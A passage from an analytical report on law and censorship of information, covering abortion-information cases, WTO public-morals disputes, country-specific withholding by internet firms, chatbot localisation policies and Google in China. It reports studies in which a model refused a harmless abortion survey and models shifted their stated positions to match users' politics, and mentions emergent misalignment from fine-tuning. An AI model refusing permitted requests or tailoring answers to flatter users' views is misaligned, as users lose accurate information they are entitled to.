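The distinction works best when abortion is lawful in a country the woman can reach. Four dissenters in *Open Door* asked whether Ireland could stop organisations from sending its residents abroad to use drugs if neighbouring countries legalised them. It probably could, but the Dublin counsellors did not promote abortion, and their complaint in Strasbourg covered only information, not travel arrangements. The analogy does show that the Court relied partly on Ireland's tolerance of travel, and a state that punished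 women for going abroad could avoid that objection. It would still face the objections about breadth and health, and it would be strange if a harsher law made censorship easier to defend.

A clinic's address is less useful where no nearby country allows abortion. Honduras, El Salvador and Nicaragua all ban abortion without exception, so a woman in Honduras who cannot afford a flight gains little from a list of clinics in Mexico. But she has even more need of medical information that doesn't help anyone break the law, such as the signs of an ectopic pregnancy, which can kill her, or when bleeding after a miscarriage is an emergency.

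The hardest case is information that helps someone commit a crime at home. In *Open Door* the Court rejected the prevention of crime as an aim, because neither the counselling nor an abortion abroad was a crime in Ireland. A state that forbids abortion pills can rely on that aim when someone explains how to get and take them. *Women on Waves* doesn't settle this, because the judges saw no serious sign of a plan to break the law. Instructions may be much of the help a person needs to use the pills, so it is hard to separate the information from the act. Still, the World Health Organization publishes guidance on taking them safely, and a woman who has already taken them needs to know when to go to hospital. A state has a much better case against people who sell the pills than against people who repeat the medical guidance.

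### Current laws on abortion information

Germany used to ban doctors from advertising abortions, and in 2017 a court fined the doctor Kristina Hänel 6,000 euros for stating on her website that she performed them. Parliament repealed the ban in 2022. Russia still forbids advertisements for abortion services, and since 2023 some of its regions have also introduced fines for "inducing" a woman to have an abortion.

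Seventeen years before *Open Door*, the US Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Bigelow v. Virginia* (1975), holding that Virginia could not punish a newspaper editor for an advertisement about lawful abortions in New York. In 2022 the Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, and about a dozen states now ban nearly all abortions, but the 2022 decision did not overrule *Bigelow*.

Some states have since tried to punish people who help women travel for an abortion. In 2023 Idaho made it a crime to help a minor get an abortion without her parents' knowledge by "recruiting, harboring, or transporting" her, even if the abortion takes place in a state that allows it. In December 2024 a federal appeals court blocked the part about recruiting, because it covered protected speech such as telling a girl about her lawful options, and let Idaho enforce the rest. Alabama's attorney general had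 threatened to prosecute groups that help women leave the state for abortions, and in 2025 a federal judge ruled that he could not.

Texas has concentrated on the supply of pills. A 2025 law lets private citizens bring suits for at least $100,000 against people who make, mail or prescribe abortion pills for use in Texas. An earlier bill, which failed in 2023, would have made internet providers block websites that help people get the pills. Several other states have passed "shield laws" to protect their doctors from such suits and from prosecution. Louisiana, Alabama and Arkansas have asked the Supreme Court to strike these laws down, according to a notice above the Center for Reproductive Rights' *Groundbreaking European Court of Human Rights judgment on access to prenatal testing*.

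### How chatbots and search engines answer

Recent studies have mostly tested chatbots' opinions on abortion. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) had several models play a woman filling in a 20-item survey about abortion. Only Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, refused outright. One of its refusals was "I cannot create content that promotes or condones abortion", although the survey had not asked it to promote or condone abortion.

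*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) examined whether models changed their position on abortion law to suit the user's politics. Google's Gemma took no position in any of its 900 answers. An OpenAI model took a position with most users, telling liberals that abortion should be "legal in nearly all cases" and offering conservatives a compromise. DeepSeek's model took a position with few users. When it did, it gave strong conservatives a strongly anti-abortion answer and everyone else a liberal one.

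Gemma's refusals are defensible, since a chatbot can explain what the law is without saying what it should be. Adapting to the user's politics is more worrying, because conservative and liberal women need the same facts about clinics and risks. The study measured opinions, so it cannot show whether the facts given also changed.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026) assessed a chatbot's answers to questions in Nepali about sexual health in general. It found 62.1% of the answers accurate and 13.8% inaccurate. Only 35.1% met all its criteria, which included safety and replying in the user's language. Such errors matter because women who used chatbots for reproductive health often made decisions based solely on the answers, according to *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026). Some of these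 women also feared that chatbots would censor information about abortion and contraception in certain states, but the study did not test for censorship.

Search engines can mislead people without refusing to answer a query. In 2022 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined Google results for abortion services in states that were about to ban abortion. About one result in ten led to an anti-abortion centre that did not provide abortions.

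### A question from Lublin

Suppose a woman in Lublin who is nine weeks pregnant asks a chatbot where she can get an abortion and what it involves. Polish law allows abortion if the pregnancy threatens her life or health or results from a crime. The law does not punish a woman for ending her own pregnancy, but anyone who unlawfully helps her do so in Poland risks up to three years in prison.

A model that refused every such question would have the same fault as the Irish injunction, because it would turn away even a rape victim or a woman with a dangerous illness, both of whom may have a lawful abortion in Poland. A model should instead explain the Polish exceptions, mention that Dutch clinics treat women from abroad, and describe the usual methods at nine weeks and the warning signs afterwards. Like the Dublin counsellors, it should leave the decision to the woman. If she wants to discuss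 continuing the pregnancy, it should help with that just as readily.

The developer might object that the user can find all this with a search engine, so a refusal does her little harm. The Court answered a similar point by observing that information from magazines came without qualified supervision and so protected women's health less well. That reply supports a chatbot less clearly than it supported the counsellors, because no nurse checks the chatbot's answers and its developer has not inspected the Dutch clinics. The health argument supports answering only if the answer is accurate, so the developer should test the model on these questions in Polish and have it cite a source the user can check.

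If she asks about ordering pills by post, the model can explain the medical risks and the law. It is less clear whether it should help her find a seller, because a Polish court might regard that as assistance, and the developer would need a lawyer's advice. If her boyfriend wants to buy the pills for her, the model should warn him that he could go to prison. If he asks how to give them to her without her knowledge, it should refuse in every country, because he would be taking the decision away from her.

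## Public morals as an exception in world trade law

A state that bans something on moral grounds may also have to defend the ban to its trading partners. The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers treaties in which its 166 members promise to open their markets to each other. Two of these, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) for goods and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), let a member depart from those promises in order to protect public morals. If another member complains, a panel of trade experts hears the case, and until 2019 the losing side could appeal to a standing Appellate Body. Panels and the Appellate Body have hardly ever questioned what a state considers immoral, but they have looked closely at whether it holds its own companies to the same standard as foreign ones.

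### The exception in three steps

A state needs the exception only if it has broken a trade rule. For services, whether it has broken one depends largely on its own promises, because each state lists the kinds of service it opens to foreign suppliers. A state that has not listed gambling can usually keep foreign casinos out without giving a moral reason.

If a measure breaches a trade obligation, the state must first show that the measure protects public morals. Article XX(a) of the GATT covers only public morals, while Article XIV(a) of the GATS also covers public order, which a footnote limits to serious threats to a fundamental interest of society.

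The measure must also be necessary. The panel weighs the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it and how much it restricts trade. It then considers alternatives that the complaining state proposes, and the defence fails if one of them is reasonably available, restricts trade less and protects morals equally well. The Strasbourg court's test of necessity is less strict about alternatives and concerns the burden on a person's right rather than on trade.

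Finally, the state has to satisfy the article's opening clause, which trade lawyers call the chapeau. The clause in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* forbids "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where like conditions prevail" and disguised restrictions on trade. It concerns how a state applies its measure, so a state with a genuine moral aim and a necessary law can still lose.

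### Antigua's betting sites

Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state of fewer than 100,000 people, licensed companies that took bets from Americans by telephone and over the internet. Three US federal laws made this a crime. In 2003 Antigua complained that these laws broke a US promise to open its market. American negotiators had included "other recreational services (except sporting)" in the country's list of commitments a decade earlier. The Appellate Body later held that this phrase covered gambling, although the United States said it had never meant it to.

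The United States replied that remote betting encouraged money laundering, fraud, addiction and gambling by children. In *US – Gambling*, the panel defined public morals as a community's or nation's standards of right and wrong conduct. It said members should have some scope to define these for themselves, "according to their own systems and scales of values". The panel noted that other countries had also restricted gambling for moral reasons, but did not require anything like a European consensus.

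The panel still ruled against the United States on necessity, because the government had not tried to negotiate with Antigua before it banned the bets. The WTO's Appellate Body reversed this in 2005. It reasoned that negotiations are not an alternative to a ban, because their outcome is uncertain. It accepted that the three laws were necessary to protect public morals, and then turned to the chapeau, the opening clause of the exception.

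The American defence failed there because another federal law, the Interstate Horseracing Act, appeared to let American companies take remote bets on races. The government argued that the Act did not override the criminal laws, but it could not show that the ban applied to American and foreign companies alike. According to a commentary by the American Society of International Law, the United States could comply by making clear that the Act did not permit remote betting. Antigua's victory would then have brought its companies no customers. Congress did not change the Act, and in 2007 WTO arbitrators let Antigua retaliate by suspending up to 21 million dollars a year of its obligations to protect American intellectual property.

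### Who screens foreign books in China

China allowed only state-owned companies to import books, newspapers, films and recordings, and relied on those companies to screen the contents. The United States complained that this broke China's promise, made when it joined the WTO in 2001, to let other companies import goods. China answered that it had to control who imported such material in order to keep out content that would harm public morals.

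In *China – Publications and Audiovisual Products* (2009), the panel adopted the definition of public morals from *US – Gambling*. It assumed that the forbidden content could do the harm China feared, since the United States did not contest this. According to ASIL's *Chinese Import Restrictions on Publications and Entertainment Products*, the panel then applied a strict standard of necessity, and China lost partly because the United States had identified less restrictive means. Chinese officials could review all the content themselves and let other companies import whatever the officials approved. In its submission on appeal, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2009) defended the panel's finding that this option was reasonably available. The Appellate Body agreed, since China had not proved that the extra work would be an undue burden.

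This alternative might change which company imported a foreign novel into China, but the government could still ban the book. The United States had asked China to censor in a way that left more business for American publishers and film studios. But Qin, a law professor who analysed the ruling, wrote that China would still have to restructure its censorship regime to comply and was apparently not prepared to do so.

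### Seals and the Inuit

In 2009 the European Union banned the sale of seal products, after many Europeans objected to the way hunters killed the animals. It made exceptions for products from hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities and from small hunts meant to protect fish stocks. Canada and Norway complained to the World Trade Organization.

According to the WTO's summary of *EC – Seal Products* (2014), the Appellate Body upheld the panel's finding that the ban was necessary to protect public morals. Canada had objected that the EU tolerated similar suffering in slaughterhouses and deer hunts. The Appellate Body replied that a member may set different levels of protection for similar moral concerns. In the Belgian slaughter case, the Strasbourg court likewise accepted that public morals include concern for animals, though Belgium's restrictions did not extend to hunting.

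The EU's defence of its seal ban failed under the chapeau of GATT Article XX. According to a law firm's note on Mondaq, the ban's exceptions mainly benefited indigenous hunters in Greenland. The EU had not properly compared the risk to seals in indigenous and commercial hunts, though the ban was meant to address seal welfare. It had also given Greenland's hunters more guidance on how to qualify than indigenous hunters elsewhere. In 2015 the EU tightened the indigenous exception and dropped the one for protecting fish stocks, but kept the ban.

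### Whether any value will do

Serpin, in *The Public Morals Exception After the WTO Seal Products Dispute*, reports the worry that the exception now has no boundaries and could hide protectionism. ASIL's *Sealing the Deal* replies that a state cannot rely on a moral concern it has invented, because the Appellate Body stressed that animal welfare really matters to Europeans. It adds that the chapeau prevents abuse.

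The chapeau is the more convincing safeguard because a state that wants to shelter local companies has to treat them better than foreign ones at some point, and a panel can see that without judging anyone's morals. By contrast, a government can describe almost any restriction in moral terms. In a 2020 case, the United States defended its tariffs on Chinese goods as protecting public morals against theft and unfair competition. The panel accepted that norms against these practices could be moral standards, but the United States lost because it had not explained how taxing the goods it had chosen would protect those standards.

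The consistency test does little to protect a minority from unjust treatment by a majority whose moral beliefs are sincere. The Strasbourg court rejected the aim of Lithuania's warning label on Macatė's fairy tales. But if a WTO member banned all children's stories about same-sex couples, both imported and local, the consistency test would give a panel no reason to object. A panel might still interpret "public morals" in the light of human rights treaties, but none of the three leading cases required it to.

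The two systems also protect different people. Only governments can bring a case at the WTO, so Antigua's betting companies needed Antigua to act for them, and a customer who wants to place a bet or read a banned book has no part in the dispute. If Marta's country fines every shop that displays a poster of the saint cheating at cards, she can go to Strasbourg, but she has no claim under trade law. If it fines only shops that sell foreign posters, the foreign printer's government could complain and would probably win, but the country could then comply by fining shops that sell domestic posters too.

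### A foreign chatbot and a local one

Suppose a country called Velland blocks a foreign chatbot because it writes erotic stories and makes jokes about the national saint. A local company's chatbot does the same but stays online. Velland has promised to treat foreign chatbots no worse than local ones, so the block breaks a trade rule, and Velland defends it under the public morals exception.

Velland can probably show the panel what its public morals are by producing its obscenity law and a few parliamentary speeches. The panel won't ask whether a joke about a saint is really immoral.

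Necessity is harder to show. Users can switch to the local chatbot in a minute, so the block contributes little to Velland's aim. The developer's government can also propose alternatives, such as an age check for the stories and a filter on the jokes for users in Velland. Velland might answer that people can get around a chatbot's filters. That is fair, and members may choose a high level of protection, but the local chatbot has no filter at all.

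Velland will almost certainly fail under the chapeau, because it has no moral reason to treat the same joke differently according to where the company is based. Its best argument is that it can fine a local company but can't easily fine a foreign one. That might justify making the foreign developer appoint a representative in Velland, but it doesn't justify the block if Velland has never fined the local company.

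Velland can comply with the ruling by unblocking the foreign chatbot, which would give its citizens their stories back, or by blocking the local one too, which would take away their remaining source. Either is acceptable under trade law. If the local chatbot had refused the same requests from the start, Velland would have had a good chance of winning. The foreign chatbot's developer learns from its government's victory only that Velland was inconsistent, because the panel will not have addressed whether the model ought to write the jokes.

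### What kind of service a chatbot is

The example assumed that Velland had opened its market to chatbots. In a real case, the parties would probably argue about that early on. Many members drew up their lists of services in the early 1990s, using categories older than most of the web. A chatbot might count as a computer service or as online information retrieval. If it makes songs and films, it might count as an audiovisual service, a sector many members never opened. If a government had opened only some of these categories, the chatbot's classification could decide the case before anyone raised public morals.

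Another question is whether a model that a customer downloads is a good or a service. In *Appellate Body Ruling in China–Publications and Audiovisual Products*, Roessler discusses a similar question, raised by other scholars, about whether a paper lottery ticket is a good or only part of a gambling service. The classification determines which agreement applies, and therefore how much the state has promised.

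Old lists can cover new technology. In the Chinese case the Appellate Body held that "sound recording distribution services" included music sold over the internet, though China said it had meant only physical products. Some governments may therefore have opened their markets to AI services without intending to, as the United States did with gambling. Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) describes a continuing debate among members over whether the rules on goods, services and intellectual property should apply to digital trade. Some members think they apply whatever the technology.

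### Appeals and negotiations in 2026

Even a clear ruling against Velland might have no effect. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocks the appointment of new members. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies. The United States refused again. It argues that the Appellate Body created new rights and obligations. Judge Wojtyczek made a similar accusation against the Strasbourg court in *Fedotova*.

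For now, a state that loses before a WTO panel can stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear cases. A WTO official quoted by Mail & Guardian counted 25 of these appeals "into the void". The United States made one of them after it lost the case in which it defended its tariffs as a protection of public morals.

Some WTO members have agreed to send appeals to arbitrators instead. This arrangement had 62 members in September 2026, covering 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. They include the EU, China, Japan and the United Kingdom, but not the United States. If Velland belonged to the arrangement and blocked a French chatbot, the EU, which brings such cases for its members, could obtain a binding result. If the chatbot were American, Velland could prevent a binding result by appealing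 to the WTO's Appellate Body, which can't currently hear cases.

Negotiations on electronic commerce have also split the WTO's members. From 1998 they had agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as downloads and streamed films, but that agreement lapsed on 30 March 2026. The Nation's *WTO members agree e-commerce duty pact after moratorium lapses* reports that Brazil opposed a four-year extension in May, and that the United States and 18 others then promised not to charge each other such duties. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that the General Council met again in October and decided nothing on the matter.

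A larger group has written a full Agreement on Electronic Commerce. On 28 March 2026, 66 members adopted a plan to apply it among themselves because they could not get the consensus needed to add it to the WTO's rules (DFAT's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026) puts their share of world trade at about 70%). It takes effect after 45 acceptances, and the EU's counts as 27. Switzerland, a participant, is consulting domestically until 28 January 2027 (Ziegler 2026, in *WTO*). The group has since grown to 67, but Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that the United States, Brazil, India and Pakistan question the deal's legal standing, and that the United States says it is not a WTO agreement.

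The agreement would do little for the developer of a blocked chatbot. The text in the WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026) bans customs duties on electronic transmissions and their content, so a party could not charge a duty on each answer a chatbot sends from another party's territory. But Article 22 carries over the public morals exceptions from the GATT and the GATS. Article 13 recognises that people benefit from using the lawful online services of their choice, but adds that no party has to adopt or change any measure as a result. Velland could join the agreement and still block the chatbot, and it would still have to answer the same questions about its local company.

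## Withholding content country by country, from web pages to chatbots

Velland blocked an entire foreign chatbot because of its erotic stories and its jokes about a saint. The developer might have avoided the block by refusing those requests from users in Velland and answering them everywhere else. Internet companies have treated web pages and posts similarly for more than twenty years, hiding an item from users in the country whose law forbids it and leaving it available elsewhere. This practice, called country-specific withholding, seems to suit a continent where the Strasbourg court lets neighbouring states set different limits on expression.

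### How a service tells where a user is

Every connection to the internet has a numerical address. Internet providers receive these addresses in blocks, and commercial databases record the country where each provider uses them. When Marta opens a page, the service looks up her address and infers which country she is in. It may also consult her phone's location, the country in her account settings or her credit card's billing address. The service keeps a list of countries for each withheld item. If Marta's country is on the list, she sees a notice or nothing at all, while someone in a country not on the list sees the item.

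The inference can be wrong. A database may be out of date, and a firm that routes all its traffic through London makes its staff in Lisbon appear to be in London too. A virtual private network (VPN) lets a user appear to be in a country she picks by relaying her traffic through it. A German on hotel wifi in Ankara gets the Turkish restrictions, and a Turk using her Turkish SIM card in Berlin may get them too, because her data often still passes through her home network.

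### Nazi memorabilia on Yahoo

In 2000 anyone in France could open Yahoo's American auction site and look at Nazi flags, medals and uniforms. French criminal law forbids displaying such things. A French anti-racist group and a French Jewish student group sued, and in May a Paris judge ordered Yahoo to keep people in France away from the auctions. Yahoo replied that it could not tell which visitors were in France.

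The judge asked three experts whether that was true. They estimated that Yahoo could correctly place about 70% of French users by their IP addresses, and close to 90% if it also asked people to declare their nationality. AOL customers were a large part of the group that Yahoo couldn't place by address, since they appeared to be in Virginia wherever they lived. In November the judge gave Yahoo three months to comply, with a penalty of 100,000 francs for each day of delay. One of the experts, Ben Laurie, soon published an apology that pointed out how easily people could evade the measure.

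In January 2001 Yahoo banned Nazi items from its auctions for everyone, although the French order covered only people in France. Yahoo said the decision was its own. An American judge then declared the order unenforceable in the United States because it violated free speech, but in 2006 an appeals court dismissed the case without settling that question. A company may reasonably decline to earn fees from swastikas. But when treating countries differently is expensive, a company can also apply the strictest law everywhere, even if it disagrees with that law.

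### Twitter's public notices

By 2012, websites could easily tell which country a user was in. That January, Twitter announced that it could withhold a post or account in a single country, where previously it could only remove content for everyone. It promised to do so only in response to a legal demand, to try to notify the author, and to put a grey notice where the post had been. It would also send the demand to Chilling Effects, a public database now called Lumen. Twitter first withheld an account that October, after police in Hanover asked it to block a banned neo-Nazi group. Users could change their country setting if Twitter had got it wrong, which also let anyone view withheld posts by choosing another country.

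The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci defended the policy because it limited the damage to one country and let readers see that something was missing. Others called for a boycott. The government of Thailand, where courts imprison people for insulting the king, welcomed the policy.

Twitter counted six government demands to remove content in the first half of 2012. In the first half of 2024 its successor, X, reported 72,703 and said it had acted on about 71% of them. Japan sent well over half, and in earlier reports most Japanese demands had concerned drugs, obscenity and moneylending, so the total doesn't measure political censorship. The figures also don't show that withholding content by country caused the growth, since the service became much larger and governments passed new laws.

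### Orders that apply worldwide

Some courts have decided that withholding in one country is not enough. Equustek, a Canadian maker of network equipment, accused a former distributor of relabelling its products and using its trade secrets. The distributor ignored court orders and kept selling from an unknown location. Google removed 345 of the distributor's pages from the Canadian version of its search engine, but the distributor moved its offers to new pages, and most of its buyers were outside Canada. In *Google v. Equustek* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld, by 7 votes to 2, an order requiring Google to remove the distributor's websites from search results worldwide. The majority doubted that any country would regard these sales as protected speech, and said Google could return to court if the order made it break a foreign law.

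The EU's Court of Justice considered the same issue twice in 2019. People in the EU can ask a search engine to drop certain links from the results for their name. In *Google v. CNIL*, the French data protection authority had fined Google 100,000 euros for refusing to drop such links from its versions for other continents. The judges held that EU law required removal throughout the EU but not beyond it, and observed that many countries have no such right or weigh privacy against access to information differently. They left national authorities free to order worldwide removal in a particular case.

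*Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook Ireland* came nine days later. A Facebook user had called an Austrian Green politician a "corrupt oaf", among other things, and Facebook had hidden the post in Austria. The judges held that EU law does not stop a national court from ordering a company to remove such a post worldwide, within the limits of international law. Such an order may also cover posts with an equivalent message, as long as the company does not have to make its own assessment of them.

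The Canadian order is easier to defend than a worldwide order against an insult to a politician. Almost every country forbids the theft of trade secrets, so few people abroad lost anything they were entitled to. But states differ widely on whether people may insult politicians, and in *Lingens* the Strasbourg court protected harsh words about an Austrian chancellor. If an Austrian judge may decide what Canadians read about Austrian politicians, a Thai judge has an equal claim to decide what they read about the Thai king. In *Handyside* the Court gave England latitude over whether a book could circulate in its own territory, and the Danish edition stayed on sale in Denmark.

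### When withholding is defensible

People who defend country-specific withholding usually attach four conditions. A public authority must make a specific legal demand. The company must hide only the item concerned, and only where the law applies. Users must learn that something is missing and why. Outsiders must be able to inspect the demands.

Critics reply that the practice makes censorship easier. A government that has to block a whole service to remove one post will annoy millions of people who use the service for other things. If the company will hide the post on request, the government gets what it wants and hardly anyone complains. Procedural conditions do not improve the law behind the demand.

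In May 2014 Twitter withheld several posts and accounts in Pakistan after an official complained of blasphemy, which can carry the death penalty there. This is a very clear example of what the critics object to. But the demands were on the public database, journalists and campaigners protested, and about a month later Twitter restored the material because the authorities had not given it enough further information. The public record did some good, but it depends on the company's willingness to maintain it, and in April 2023 Twitter stopped sending demands to Lumen.

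Both sides are partly right. Withholding is an improvement if the alternative is a national block or worldwide removal, but it makes things worse if the government would never have dared to block the service. A company can seldom be sure which is true, and it has an interest in believing the first. It can also refuse and leave the country, but then its users there lose the service.

### Filters, instructions and extra training

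A judge can read an existing post before ruling on it. A chatbot writes its answer only when someone asks, and may word it differently for the next person. If Marta's country forbids captions that mock the saint, the developer has to change what the system will write, because there is no existing caption to hide.

One way is to filter requests or answers. The developer can easily switch the filter on for a single country and have it display a notice whenever it blocks something. But a filter that looks for the saint's name near the word "cards" would also block a news report about Marta's fine.

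Another method is to give the model an extra instruction for that country. A model can take context into account better than a crude filter, but it has to interpret the instruction. If it is told not to mock the saint, it may refuse to summarise the court's judgment or to repeat a harmless joke that priests have told for centuries. Outsiders cannot check whether the instruction was too broad or the model interpreted it too broadly unless the company publishes the instruction.

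The most thorough method is extra training on examples of the answers wanted in that country, and its effects are the hardest to contain. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that training can accidentally teach unintended behaviour and that a model may generalise from its training in unexpected ways. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) reported that a model trained only to write insecure code also began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Training a model to respect one saint could similarly make it overly cautious about religion in general. Extra training also makes notices of withheld content unreliable, because a filter can record every answer it blocks, whereas a retrained model may write a milder caption with no sign of what is missing.

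It is also harder to tell where a chatbot's user is. A travel firm in Berlin that builds a chatbot on someone else's model may send every request from its own computers. The model's developer then sees a request from Berlin, even if the traveller is in Ankara.

The condition of a specific legal demand is the hardest to apply to chatbots. Twitter had promised to wait for a demand before withholding content, but no court has ruled on a text that nobody has written, so a chatbot's developer must read the general law and guess how judges would apply it. Even if a court bans a particular caption, the model can produce many variations on it, and the developer has to decide which are equivalent. The Court of Justice said a company should not have to make that kind of independent assessment.

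The public record would also need a new form. A developer could publish its rules for each country, the law behind each rule, and a set of test questions with the answers users receive inside and outside the country. Outsiders could then check whether a rule against insulting a saint also affected answers about church history. They would need to run each question several times because a model's answers vary by chance. Answers may also already differ between languages unintentionally.

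### OpenAI's policy of February 2026

On 6 February 2026 OpenAI explained in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* how it intends to adapt ChatGPT to individual countries. Its reason was that few countries can build the most advanced models themselves, while many governments want one that suits their language, laws and culture. The company was already piloting a version for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum and teaching methods, and was exploring pilots with other countries.

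The Estonian pilot, at least as OpenAI describes it, raises few of the problems in this section. A chemistry pupil in Tartu loses nothing by getting exercises that match her textbook. Cases in which a government wants an answer changed or left out are harder.

The company sets several limits for those. It says it will not let any deployment of its models enable persecution or mass surveillance, or be used to manipulate people or erode participation in civic life. In products it offers directly to consumers, people must have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. Localisation may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires an omission, the model must tell the user in each response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it. The model must also identify anything it has added.

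OpenAI's *Model Spec* contains an exception that the February announcement leaves out. The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) ranks its instructions by authority, with "guidelines" on matters such as style at the bottom, below rules on truthfulness and objectivity. Localisation in consumer products may never override anything above a guideline, "except as it relates to legal compliance". OpenAI has therefore ruled out slanting ChatGPT's facts to suit a country's preferences, but has left room to omit facts that a country's law forbids.

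Another section of the document tells the model to operate within applicable law, including local law for local deployments, consistent with the company's broadest principles. Changes that the law requires must not undermine users' ability to form informed opinions, and the model must disclose omissions here too. The first draft, in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), was far less detailed. It told models not to promote illegal activity and noted that legality may depend on where the developer and user are. The company revised the document again in December 2025 and August 2026. The entries on those revisions in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention small edits but no change to localisation.

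If the models follow these rules, they meet the condition of notice better than many websites do. The rules meet the other conditions less well, because they do not require a court order or specific demand before a model omits something, and they do not promise a public list of the laws applied in each country. It is also hard to see how a model can preserve the balance of facts while leaving out a forbidden one. A summary of a disputed election that omits the opposition's evidence is unbalanced even with a notice at the bottom, though readers who see the notice will know to look elsewhere.

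OpenAI encourages businesses that build on its models, and organisations that manage their own ChatGPT subscriptions, to follow the consumer principles, but does not require it. These organisations may include education ministries and other government departments. OpenAI says that the principles may not make sense in every case and that users can always turn to the consumer product, but this helps only if they are free to use it and know that the answers differ.

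### A version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates

On the day OpenAI published its policy, the news site Semafor reported that the company was working on a special version of ChatGPT with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose chairman is the UAE president's brother and national security adviser (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). OpenAI officials told Semafor that the version was for the UAE government to use. Unnamed people familiar with the project said it would accommodate the country's political outlook and speech restrictions as well as its language. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

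The last claim is the most serious and has the least support. It describes what the UAE hoped for while the details were still under discussion, so it does not show that OpenAI agreed. Albergotti also reports that the company would further train an existing model because building a new one would cost too much.

Ordinary ChatGPT would remain available in the UAE. According to the same article, OpenAI plans to adapt it where Emirati law prohibits content and to tell users when a restriction applies. Albergotti gives the example of a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ content, where a user who asks about gay rights might be told that the request violates the law. In most such countries, that response would go further than the law requires, because asking what rights gay people have is not promoting anything. Wrongly telling people that their question is illegal could also frighten them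 more than saying nothing would.

Albergotti expects governments to find AI models harder to control than social media, since people can run freely available models on their own devices. This probably weakens the objection that withholding makes censorship easy only slightly, because most people use whatever their phone, school or employer gives them. An official who is given a government chatbot at work, for example, has little reason to install another.

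OpenAI's ties with Abu Dhabi have since grown. In November 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed agreements there, including a partnership with G42 and the state oil company, according to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026). The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) describes others on public services and schools. OpenAI was seeking money from Gulf investors at the time, which gives it a motive to be accommodating. But the deals are not evidence that it has delivered the version Semafor described, or that any version follows a political line.

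If a chatbot did adopt a government's outlook, the label "withholding" would no longer fit. Suppose a civil servant in Abu Dhabi asks for a briefing on foreign criticism of the country's labour laws. Under OpenAI's rule on notices, the chatbot could leave out forbidden material but would have to tell him so. A model trained to share the government's outlook could instead give him a fluent briefing that hardly mentions the critics, and he would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

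## Complying with local censorship or leaving the market

A company that meets a country's censorship demand by withholding content there has already decided to stay, though it could have fought the demand or left. Internet firms have tried all three, sometimes one after another.

### Five responses to one order

Suppose a country called Velland orders a foreign developer to stop its chatbot from answering questions about a bribery case against the interior minister. The developer can comply and say nothing. It can leave out only what the order names, tell users that something is missing, and publish the order. It can challenge the order in Velland's courts. It can keep serving people in Velland from abroad, where Velland's police can't arrest its staff or search its servers, and risk being blocked. Or it can stop offering the chatbot in Velland.

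A company can combine some of these options, for instance by obeying an order while it appeals. Serving a country from abroad protects employees and private data but leaves the government with few ways to pressure the company short of blocking its service. Some governments therefore require foreign platforms to appoint a local representative.

### Google in China

From 2000, Google ran a Chinese version of its search engine on computers outside China. In autumn 2002, users in China could not reach it at all. Google refused to filter its results, and access mostly returned within about two weeks, but Chinese internet providers went on filtering its traffic. In *Testimony of Google Inc*, Schrage (2006) told the US House of Representatives that people in China could not reach the site about 10% of the time. Baidu, a Chinese competitor, grew from 2.5% of the search market in 2003 to 46% in 2005.

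In January 2006 Google opened google.cn, a faster local site whose results it filtered itself. In *Google in China*, a post on the company's blog, McLaughlin (2006) conceded that filtering compromised Google's mission, but argued that failing to offer search to a fifth of humanity compromised it far more. Google told users when it had removed links, left its unfiltered Chinese site running, and kept Gmail off Chinese servers. In 2005 a Chinese court had sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison after Yahoo gave the authorities information about his email account.

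Google removed pages in France and Germany after a court order or legal notice, but in China it had to work out for itself what officials wanted. The journalist Clive Thompson reported in the *New York Times Magazine* in 2006 that Google's engineers set up a computer in China, tried sites one by one and listed those that the national filter blocked. According to *Google.cn Filtering* (2006), a test by the OpenNet Initiative, a research group, google.cn left out the entire BBC News and Human Rights Watch sites.

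In January 2010, Google announced that it would stop censoring its search results in China. Its statement, which the Economic Observer's *Google to Stop Censoring Search Results in China* (2010) reprints, described a cyberattack from China aimed partly at activists' Gmail accounts. Google had also found that outsiders were routinely reading the mail of dozens of other rights advocates, probably after tricking them or infecting their computers, so keeping Gmail's servers abroad had not protected these advocates. Google gave these attacks and a year of tighter limits on online speech as its reasons for the decision.

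In March 2010 Google redirected google.cn to its uncensored Hong Kong site. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) explains that the Chinese government had called self-censorship "a non-negotiable legal requirement". The company kept researchers and sales staff in China, so it left only in part. Index on Censorship's *Google adopt “new approach” in Chinese censorship battle* (2010) reports that in June, after officials threatened Google's licence, the company replaced the redirect with a page that linked to the Hong Kong site. By the end of 2014 China had blocked nearly all of Google's services.

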